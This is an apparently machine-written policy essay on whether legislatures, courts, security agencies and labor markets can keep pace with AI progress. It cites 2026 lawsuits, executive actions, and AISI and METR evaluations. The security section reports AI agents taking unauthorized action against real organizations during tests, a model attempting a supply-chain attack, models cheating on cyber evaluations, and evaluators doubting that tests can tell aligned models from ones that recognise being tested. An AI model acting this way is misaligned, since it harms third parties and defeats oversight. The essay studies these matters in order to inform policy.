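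The convention works by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. The United States proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has resisted binding rules. The lag is at least thirteen years, because the adjustment is not finished and may never be finished.

Some treaties take less time. Scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer in May 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits the chemicals responsible, in September 1987. They had been negotiating about ozone for several years by then, few companies made the chemicals, and substitutes were expected. Military powers that see AI as a source of advantage have less reason to agree to limit it.

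### Should AI wait for legislatures?

The best argument for letting legislatures set the pace is that slowing AI is a large decision and they have the clearest right to make it. A slower pace might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also delay treatments for people who are dying now. Voters can remove legislators who make this trade-off badly. A statute also lasts longer than the alternatives. Kornbluh notes that the Trump administration reversed President Biden's executive order on AI. A president can do that alone, but repealing a law requires Congress. Amodei is frustrated with the delay but accepts that governments often have good reason to be slow, since their powers are grave and dangerous to use hastily.

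However, a rule that makes AI wait for legislators would give great power to anyone who can stop a bill. In the US Senate, 41 of the 100 members can usually block legislation. If AI could not advance until Congress acted, those 41 could halt it by doing nothing, even if most voters and most members of Congress wanted it to continue. The rule itself would cause part of the delay.

The other objection is that a legislature rarely needs a new law for every new model. The table multiplies three of the lags above by three possible numbers of new laws per generation of AI to give the months a legislature would need for each generation.

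| Case used for the lag | Lag (months) | New law every generation | One generation in five | One in twenty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from proposal to enforcement for general-purpose models | 63 | 63 | 12.6 | 3.2 |
| California, from SB 1047's introduction to SB 53 in force | 23 | 23 | 4.6 | 1.2 |
| EU postponement of the high-risk rules | 8 | 8 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

Even at the EU's pace of one law every five years, a legislature could keep up with a new generation of AI roughly every three months if only one generation in twenty needed a new law. If every generation needed one, the legislature would limit AI to one new generation every five years.

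Legislatures can reduce their workload mainly by delegating. They set the goal and the penalties once, and an agency updates the details. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but the Commission can change that threshold without a new Act. Amodei's proposed testing regime, modelled on aviation, would work similarly. Senator Mark Kelly's framework would give scientific, defense, intelligence and health agencies six months to define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards that each level requires.

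Agencies miss deadlines too, so Kornbluh wants default rules that take effect when an agency misses one. Congress did this for hazardous waste in 1984, when it banned the disposal of certain wastes on land from fixed dates unless the Environmental Protection Agency had set treatment standards by then. This gave companies that wanted to keep using landfills a reason to want the standards finished. A similar rule for AI might forbid training models above some level of capability until the responsible agency had published its safety standards.

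When legislatures delegate work to other institutions, those institutions have delays too. The EU delegated technical standards to a committee, whose delay helped push back the high-risk rules by 16 months for stand-alone systems and a year for those inside products. When the AI Office was about to receive its enforcement powers, its evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). 高 reported that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, had complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post.

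Delegation to agencies has also become legally weaker in the United States. Kornbluh points out that the Supreme Court has let the president fire the heads of most independent agencies at will and has told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of the law. The more Congress leaves to an agency, the more often a company can challenge a rule as going beyond the statute, and the rule may be delayed until a court decides.

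## Do courts lag behind AI or fill the gap left by legislatures?

A judge can block a law, or order a company to stop doing something, within days. Courts take far longer to work out what the law requires of AI companies in general, and could easily need more than the 48 months in the worked example. A lawsuit over a new agency rule might therefore delay it for two weeks or for ten years.

### Days for an injunction, years for a doctrine

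An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something. In US federal courts a judge can issue a temporary restraining order on the day someone asks for it, though it usually expires within 14 days. A preliminary injunction can last until the case ends. To get one, applicants must show that they will probably win, that they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, and that fairness to both sides and the public interest favor it.

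California's governor signed a law against deceptive AI-generated election content on 17 September 2024. Christopher Kohls, who makes parody videos, sued the same day, and a federal judge blocked most of the law on 2 October. The judge struck it down in August 2025.

Judges can act this quickly because at first they only estimate who will win. A settled answer that lawyers can rely on across the country takes much longer. A district judge's ruling does not bind other judges, so the question has to reach the appeals courts, which may disagree with one another until the Supreme Court steps in. Oracle sued Google in August 2010 for copying parts of the Java programming platform into Android. Android was running on most of the world's smartphones by April 2021, when the Supreme Court ruled that the copying was fair use, which lets people copy protected work without permission for certain purposes.

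Most federal civil cases end much sooner. In the year to 30 June 2026, the median case took 6.9 months from filing to its end in the district court, according to U.S. Courts' *Judicial Caseload Profile*. For cases that went to trial, the median time from filing to trial was 33.7 months. In the Southern District of New York, which is hearing the New York Times' case against OpenAI, the medians were 6.3 and 38.4 months.

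The national median time to disposition was 22.5 months a year earlier, apparently because courts closed many old cases that year. The number of civil cases more than three years old fell from about 261,000 to 124,000. The median counts only cases that closed during the year, so its later drop does not mean that judges became three times as fast.

The median time to disposition is also a poor guide to how fast courts answer new legal questions. U.S. Courts' *Table C-5* counts 355,243 civil cases for the year to 30 September 2025, of which only 1,462, or about one in 240, ended during a trial. Parties settle or drop many of the others, often before a judge has decided anything of wider interest. The wait for a trial also varies by district. For the same year, U.S. Courts' *Table T-3* gives medians of 15.6 months in Eastern Virginia and 62.4 months in New Jersey.

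### Copyright: two lawsuits and no settled answer

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying millions of its articles to train the models behind ChatGPT. In May 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, but the main question is still open. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that publishers asserting rights in 10.8 million works were still waiting in early November 2026 for a ruling on summary judgment, which decides a case without a trial.

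The judge has to decide whether training is fair use, and the US government has argued that it is. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, agrees that training was probably fair use but argues that fetching web pages and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers probably is not. A ruling on training could therefore leave the question of reproduction open.

Authors got a result sooner in Bartz v. Anthropic. The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other writers sued in August 2024. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training chatbots on copyrighted books was legal but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. Another judge approved the settlement on 20 July 2026 (Associated Press, *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books*, 2026).

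The settlement compensated authors but ended the case before an appeals court could review Alsup's reasoning. Two days after Alsup's ruling, another federal judge in San Francisco, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta in a similar case, but he suggested that training would often be illegal because a flood of AI-written books could ruin the market for the originals. Neither opinion binds the judge in New York.

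The payment did not obviously slow Anthropic down either. The company announced $13 billion of new investment in the same week as the settlement.

### Harm to chatbot users

In February 2024, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III died by suicide after months of intimate conversations with characters on the chatbot app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, that October. According to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the defendants, including Google, mainly argued that the First Amendment barred every claim and that the app was not a product under product liability law.

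In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of a suit against Google and Character.AI over a teenager's suicide go ahead. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that she held the Character.AI app to be a product for claims about defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it.

This was a preliminary ruling. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim. Defendants have no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately, as FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* points out. The parties then settled (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*), so no jury decided whether the app was defective. Goldman warns in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like Garcia's may give plaintiffs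 false hope.

Many more suits followed. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over their son's suicide. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law, which represents families and other plaintiffs, announced three new suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by the parents of a woman with epilepsy, who allege that ChatGPT in effect practised medicine without a licence when it designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept their daughter alive.

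### How many generations behind?

In the table, a new generation is a whole-number increase in the version of the defendant's main model, such as from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The count is conservative because it leaves out large advances in between, such as OpenAI's first reasoning model. Character.AI did not number its models this way, so the count for Garcia uses Google's model numbers.

| Case | Filed | Ruling | Months | New generations |
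|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times v. OpenAI | December 2023 | None on fair use by early November 2026 | 34 so far | 2 (GPT-5 and GPT-6) |
| Bartz v. Anthropic, fair use | August 2024 | June 2025 | 10 | 1 (Claude 4) |
| Bartz v. Anthropic, settlement approval | August 2024 | July 2026 | 23 | 2 (Claude 4 and 5) |
| Garcia v. Character Technologies, motion to dismiss | October 2024 | May 2025 | 7 | 1 (Gemini 2) |

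The Raine family's complaint against OpenAI concerned GPT-4o, which the company had replaced with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model earlier in the month they sued.

These counts make courts look further behind than they are. Whether a chatbot app can be a defective product does not depend on which model runs it, so Conway's reasoning would apply equally to an app built on next year's models. Many generations of models may raise few or no new legal questions, and so may add little to courts' work.

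Courts can also take up many questions at once, since there are 677 federal district judgeships. The Supreme Court hears only about 60 cases a year, but most disputes never need to reach it.

### Can courts manage without new statutes?

The best reason to think courts don't limit the pace of AI is that much of the law they need already exists. Negligence law requires companies to take reasonable care, and product liability makes manufacturers pay for injuries that defective products cause. Neither depends on a list of approved technologies. In 1916 New York's highest court held, without needing a statute on car accidents, that Buick owed a duty of care to a driver who was hurt when a wheel collapsed, even though he had bought the car from a dealer. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* proposes modest steps on AI and relies on the same judge-made law to give people redress.

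Companies may also change their behavior long before a court rules. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raine family sued. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Both companies acted before a verdict, but they were also under pressure from regulators and the press, so the lawsuits were not the only cause.

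Lawsuits can speed up legislatures too. The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* credits cases like Garcia's with prompting chatbot bills in seven states in 2025. That is a campaign group's account, and some of the bills might have appeared anyway.

In 1984, the economist Steven Shavell set out when liability works better than regulation. He argued that liability works well when companies know more about their risks than regulators do, and that it costs less to run because courts get involved only when something goes wrong. It works badly when companies can't pay for all the harm they cause or are likely to escape being sued, for example because victims can't trace the harm to them. All of these points apply to AI, and the weaknesses matter more as the possible harm grows.

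### Harm that nobody can pay for

Courts award damages after harm has occurred. Garcia's suit may have made chatbots safer for other children, but she could bring it only after her son had died.

Plaintiffs also cannot collect more than the defendant has. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, blaming high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million and an opening bid of $20 million. Families with claims against the company may have to compete with its other creditors, though some can also sue richer defendants, as Garcia sued Google.

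The threat of damages also gives a startup less reason to be careful than it gives Google, because a startup has less to lose. According to Garcia's complaint, Google cited its safety and fairness policies in 2021 when it refused to release an earlier chatbot model that the founders of Character Technologies had worked on. The founders left and launched Character.AI about a year later.

For a large enough catastrophe, every company is in the startup's position. If an accident has probability p and would cause harm H, the expected harm is p × H. A company with assets A expects to pay at most

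p × min(H, A).

Suppose a company worth $50 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company's expected liability is only $50 million, because it can lose no more than it is worth. A safety measure that costs $1 billion and halves the risk would prevent $5 billion of expected harm but reduce the company's expected liability by only $25 million. If liability were its only motive, the company would not pay for the measure. It would face even this liability only if courts still worked after the damage and someone survived to sue.

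The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed narrowing this gap with punitive damages. When an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts would add damages to reflect the larger risk, so companies would pay for some of the danger in advance. This might work for some near misses, but a court would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that did not happen. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, so the damages for a small harm would still be far less than a $10 trillion loss.

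In November 2026 Amodei argued for both liability and regulation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei writes that AI regulation should neither replace nor weaken existing tort liability, the duty to compensate people for wrongful harm. He thinks companies should be responsible when they fail to take reasonable care, and that complying with AI legislation should not protect them from lawsuits. He also thinks liability alone is not enough to ensure safety. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Anthropic, agrees on both points.

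Compliance with a statute should not be a complete defense, because statutes go out of date. If it were, a company could ignore any danger discovered since the law passed, possibly for years. Negligence law lets a court ask what a reasonable company would have done with the knowledge it had at the time. Applying that standard is probably the most useful way for courts to fill the gap that slow legislatures leave.

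### What a pacing rule could ask of courts

It would be unreasonable to make developers wait to release new AI models until courts have settled the law on the current generation. If every generation raised a question that took as long to settle as Oracle's, developers could release about one generation a decade. As with a rule that made developers wait for Congress, anyone who gained from delay could slow the whole industry, here by filing another appeal.

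A pacing rule could more reasonably require that lawsuits remain a real threat while AI advances. Injured people would need to keep their right to sue, and companies would have to keep records of which model did what and carry enough insurance or capital to pay for ordinary harms. Regulators could check most of this before allowing a faster pace, without waiting for any case to finish.

Courts should also be able to stop a dangerous model quickly, which is harder than blocking a statute. A private plaintiff in federal court has to show a concrete injury that has already happened or is imminent, and a general fear of catastrophe would probably not qualify. A legislature could partly solve this problem by authorizing a public official to seek an emergency order. A judge could then rule within days, but only if someone had already tested the model and found the danger.

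## Can security agencies keep up with dangerous capabilities?

Most of the people who look for dangers in new AI models work for governments or independent evaluators. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, tests the most capable models for dangerous abilities. Its American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Intelligence and cyber agencies, such as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), track attackers and advise others on defenses. METR, a nonprofit, evaluates models and reviews AI companies' safety claims, usually with the companies' agreement.

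Security agencies have to find a danger and decide what to do about it, and then many people have to put defenses in place. The worked example used a single lag of 9 months for all three steps. In practice, a test can take four days and a decision three, while defenses take months. Most of the evidence below concerns hacking because it is the best-measured dangerous capability.

### What AISI found in 2026

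AISI measures hacking ability on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. No model had finished The Last Ones, a small range with weak defenses, until Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in tests that AISI published in April. The simulated attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete it, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview did better on The Last Ones and also solved Cooling Tower, AISI's other range at the time, according to Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

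AISI therefore needed harder tests. It spent five months designing, building and securing a range called Zero Energy, which follows many standard defensive practices and has no planted way in. It expected the range to stay difficult for some time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run.

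| Result published | Model | Range | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

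*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The test conditions favored the models in several ways. AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, and no security team was watching the network or responding. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, roughly as if an attacker already had a foothold. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to navigate but also fewer ways in. So the result does not show that a member of the public could use the model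 to break into a well-run bank. But AISI considers it a minimum for what the models can do, since they might achieve more with more time or better prompting.

Irregular, a security company, got a more mixed result when it tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* puts the model's success rate on hard challenges at 39%, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

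AISI has also had trouble predicting progress. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. An agency that uses such a forecast to plan its work a year ahead will probably not have enough difficult tests.

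Running a test is much faster than building one. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI published its safety documentation on 17 November. At the median price, all 12 runs would have cost about $2,000. The range took five months to build, and it stopped separating the best models from one another the first time AISI used it.

### METR's doubts about tests for misalignment

It is easier to find out whether a model can break into a network than whether it would do so against its developer's wishes. In August 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of 15 July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October.

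Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training reassured them much less. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

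Anthropic's own *Risk Report* (2026) gives some reasons for doubt in its limitations. Models might have hidden capabilities, they might recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, and their behavior might change suddenly as they grow. If a model behaves well because it recognizes a test, the result is little evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. More broadly, Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from advanced AI, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that good scores on alignment benchmarks may only mean that training taught the models to game them.

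This makes METR's agreement with Anthropic less reassuring than it sounds. If the models are safe mainly because they are weak, the argument that they are safe becomes less convincing with each generation, and evaluators will need evidence about alignment that they do not yet know how to collect.

METR's access was also limited. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR had much more non-public data for its November review of a different section, on the risk that AI will automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

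If so, METR's warning reached the public 113 days after the date it applied to. The October review came 97 days after that date. The previous round had the same problem. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February report that covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the findings did not apply to it.

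### The US government acted in days

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The Al Habtoor Research Centre notes that the order expressly created no licensing requirement. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos 5 model, on 9 June. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreigners from using the two models, and Anthropic had to withdraw them. They returned 19 days later, on 1 July.

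OpenAI came under similar pressure that month. It had planned a general release of GPT-5.6 but, at the White House's request, initially limited the model to a few government-approved organisations, according to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, quotes OpenAI as saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default". RANE itself worries that the restrictions will slow American companies and help Chinese competitors.

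The legal basis for such decisions is disputed. Before the export controls, Just Security argued that the president could not require companies to get approval for their models unless an existing or new statute authorized it, and that courts would quickly block any attempt to do so without that authority. Export-control law is an existing authority, but Congress wrote it to keep sensitive goods and technology out of foreign hands. Using it to decide which models Americans may have goes well beyond that purpose.

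The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the voluntary testing programme was really an involuntary system of preapproval. The left-leaning Center for American Progress made the same charge in the title of its article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The article reports that the administration apparently finalised its framework in early August but declined to publish it, which makes it hard for companies to prepare.

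Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, said the current administration was unprepared because it had dismissed the risks and so had not hired the experts it needed. The result, he said in remarks reported by PYMNTS, was an opaque, "almost vibes-based" system. Khan is a political opponent, but the sequence of events fits his account, since the government restricted two models before it had set up the testing framework that its own order called for.

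The June decisions show that a government can restrict a model within days if it believes it has the legal power, but they are poor evidence that it can decide well at that speed. The 30 days in the executive order would be ample for running existing tests, since AISI needed four days in November, but too short to build a new range for a model too capable for the old ones to test.

In Britain, by contrast, AISI has built up a large body of tests but is a research organisation within a government department and has no power to block a release. After the November tests, OpenAI itself rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. OpenAI defines that level partly as the ability to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. It then launched the model with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for customers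 who wanted fewer restrictions. AISI agreed with the rating, but OpenAI could have released the model even if AISI had objected.

### Patches and Project Glasswing

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it withheld the model from general release and gave it to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. This programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to give defenders a head start.

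The head start was short. By May AISI had found GPT-5.5 about as capable at hacking as Mythos Preview. Fable 5, a public model of the same class as Mythos, came out about two months after Glasswing began, although its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of their safeguards, take longer to catch up. AISI estimated this summer that recent ones performed about as well at hacking as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. But AISI cautioned that its results did not predict whether open models would match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

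Defenders have used the time to fix an unusually large number of software flaws. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand in a month (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). AI helped them find and fix these flaws faster.

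A security patch protects only the people who install it. Verizon's 2024 study of data breaches estimated that organisations took about 55 days after a patch's release to fix half of the critical vulnerabilities that attackers were known to be exploiting. About 8% were still unfixed after a year. At that rate, even if a patch had been ready on Glasswing's first day, nearly half of the affected systems would still have been exposed when Fable 5 came out. The WannaCry attack of May 2017, which disrupted hospitals across England, spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier.

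The NCSC now wants organisations to reduce what they expose to the internet and to install urgent patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Many will struggle to do so. Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, explains why by citing security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical while defenders' are political. An attacker can let an AI agent act freely on a network and accept that it will sometimes break things. But a hospital that lets an agent rewrite its network settings may lose its patient records, so somebody has to approve the change and take the blame if it fails. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports Chismon's conclusion that AI-enabled attacks will probably increase while automated defences struggle to keep pace.

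Until September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. By late November, the NCSC was reporting a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers mostly used ready-made hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones, and none of the weaknesses they exploited were new.

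Attackers seem to have done most of the recent damage with older flaws and with models some way behind the best. Slowing the most capable models today would not take away the tools attackers already have, but it would delay the open models they will get next year.

The table collects the times so far. They measure different things, so adding them up would not give a total lag.

| Task | Time |
|---|---|
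| Run an existing test on a new model (Zero Energy) | 4 days |
| Build a harder test (Zero Energy) | 5 months |
| Publish an outside review of a company's risk claims (METR, October) | 97 days after the date the claims covered |
| Restrict a released model (Fable 5) | 3 days |
| Lift the restriction | 19 days |
| Fix half of known exploited critical vulnerabilities | 55 days after the patch |

Cyber defense is also unusually fast. A software company can send a patch to millions of computers overnight, but nothing similar exists for a new disease. Scientists developed COVID-19 vaccines at record speed in 2020, yet Britain approved the first one to complete a large trial nearly eleven months after the virus's genome was published. If a model could help somebody make a new pathogen, discovering this four days after training would help a great deal only if the developer then kept the model from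 people who would misuse it.

### Staff, budgets and security clearances

Testing institutes have grown quickly from a very small base. The UK's AISI had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year, making it the best-funded body of its kind. Congress gave the American institute up to $10 million for the 2024 financial year. Both governments also draw on larger intelligence agencies, whose AI budgets are mostly secret, so these figures understate what the governments could spend in an emergency.

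Security clearances limit how fast an agency can hire, even if it has the money. A tester may need one to work with classified information about biological weapons or foreign hackers. In late 2024 the US government took about 249 days to process a top-secret clearance, averaged over the fastest 90% of cases. If an American agency had responded to Mythos Preview in April 2026 by recruiting uncleared experts, they might therefore not have started on classified tests until December. If the length of hacking task that models can complete doubled every 4.7 months, it would have more than tripled while they waited.

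Some of the work doesn't need a security clearance, since private firms and academics do a good deal of testing without classified information. Governments can also sometimes grant temporary clearances. But because full clearances take time, an agency should hire before it is overloaded.

Testing also takes staff time because testers now have to contain the dangerous behavior they are testing for. During one of AISI's cyber tests in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. AISI investigated why one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted an attack through the software supply chain, and in October it announced security changes to its testing systems. Making tests more secure may also make them slower.

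### Does every new model need a new assessment?

Security agencies plausibly have the most work to do of the five institutions. Most new models raise no new question for Congress or the courts, but any of them might have acquired a dangerous ability, and nobody can tell without testing. AISI thinks that hacking ability increasingly emerges as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. A developer's assurance that it did not train a model to hack is therefore not a good reason to skip the test.

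One assessment per generation may be too few. The Decoder reports that the earlier version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and the later version in 6, so a test of the earlier version would have underestimated the later one. The workload also grows with the number of companies. AISI has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, but it plans to test other developers' models. If five companies each release a model in every generation and each model needs testing twice, that makes ten assessments per generation.

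The opposing view is that most of this work can be automated. A computer can check whether a model has taken over a network, and it can run dozens of attempts at once. Ten four-day assessments would take 40 days even if AISI ran them one after another. Building new tests is slower, but if every generation of models required a new range that took five months to build, one team could keep up with a new generation every five months, and two teams working in parallel could keep up with one every two and a half months. Hiring a second team would be expensive, but it would cost much less than slowing an industry.

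Automation has already made possible some reviews that people could never do by hand. After Claude models broke into real companies' systems during tests, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million records of its models' activity. A simple scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

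In the same episode, Anthropic's earlier search, also automated, had covered about 141,000 records but missed a set in which Claude had internet access. The company found the missing set, which contained the fourth incident, only while assembling records to share with METR, an outside evaluator. Without METR's request, the mistake might have lasted much longer. Using Claude to review Claude has another weakness, since a flaw in the model's judgment could affect both the behavior and the review.

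Models also cheat on tests, and AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds a shortcut to the answer can look more capable than it is, so someone has to read at least some of the records to interpret the score. AISI has built software to help with this, but people still have to decide what counts as cheating.

Automation helps testers most where success is easy to check, as it is in hacking. A faster testing institute would catch dangerous models sooner, but hospitals and small businesses would still take weeks or months to install the patches. For cyberattacks, the speed of defenders is therefore more likely than the speed of testers to limit how fast AI can safely advance. Defenders need time between the first tests of a model and the day attackers get something equally good. A developer can provide some of that time by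 delaying release, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and can keep building its next model in the meantime.

Delaying release does much less about a model that might act against its own developer, because the danger begins during training and internal use. METR can review a company's evidence in a few weeks, and could probably do so faster with more staff, but reviewers still couldn't tell whether a well-behaved model is aligned or has merely recognised the test. Nobody knows how long it will take to invent a test that can distinguish the two, so the security agencies' lag for this danger is unknown, and a pace based on 9 months or any other number would be a guess.

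## How fast can labor markets absorb displaced workers?

Labor markets are probably the slowest of the five institutions. In the worked example, each adjustment took them 60 months, but many workers who lost factory jobs to Chinese imports after 2000 had still not recovered their earnings by 2019. Economists have good data on this lag, but they disagree about whether slowing a technology helps the workers it displaces and whether giving those workers money would help more.

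### Why speed matters even if the total stays the same

Suppose automation will eventually displace a million people, and 100,000 jobs that suit them open up each year. If the displacement takes ten years, everyone can move straight into a new job. If the same million people are displaced over two years, 500,000 lose their jobs each year, and 800,000 are still waiting for work at the end of the second year. The average wait is four years and the longest is eight.

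A slower transition also lets employers cut more jobs through retirement instead of layoffs. If 3% of the people in an occupation retire each year and employers don't replace them, the occupation shrinks by about 26% in ten years but only 6% in two. Young people also have more time to notice that an occupation is declining and choose another.

Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Fast to Adjust*, turns this into a model of AI adoption. Automation follows an S-shaped curve towards a fixed final level, so speed changes only the timing. If ī is the share of jobs that firms eventually automate and κ is the speed of adoption, displacement peaks at a rate of

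ī × κ / 4.

Doubling the speed of adoption therefore doubles the peak. Displaced workers either retrain successfully or leave the labor force for good, and more of them leave when adoption is fast. Firms ignore the crowding they cause, so they automate faster than is best for society. Better retraining raises the speed that is best for society.

Levy Yeyati's result about permanent exits depends on the assumption that long queues or low wages make displaced workers give up sooner. If workers instead retrain at a constant rate ρ and give up at a constant rate μ, the share who leave for good is μ/(ρ + μ), whether adoption takes five years or fifty. The assumption is plausible, but the paper is a theoretical argument and doesn't measure how strong the effect is. Even without this effect, faster adoption would cause higher peak unemployment.

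Automation-related job losses also tend to cluster in recessions. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) cites research suggesting that up to 90% of them happen in a recession's first year. Steady AI progress might therefore still produce sudden waves of layoffs if companies adopt the technology gradually but wait for a downturn to cut staff.

In a typical month of 2025, US employers hired more than 5 million people and laid off about 1.7 million. The labor market could easily absorb an extra million displaced workers if they could take any open job, but many openings require different skills, pay much less or are in another part of the country.

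### What happened to regions that competed with China

China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from 3.1% in 1991 to 17.6% in 2015. By 2011 Chinese competition had eliminated about 1 million manufacturing jobs and 2.4 million jobs overall in the United States, according to MIT's *Q&A* with the economist David Autor. US employers ordinarily lay off 2.4 million people in less than two months. The losses from Chinese competition were spread over more than a decade, but they fell heavily on particular towns.

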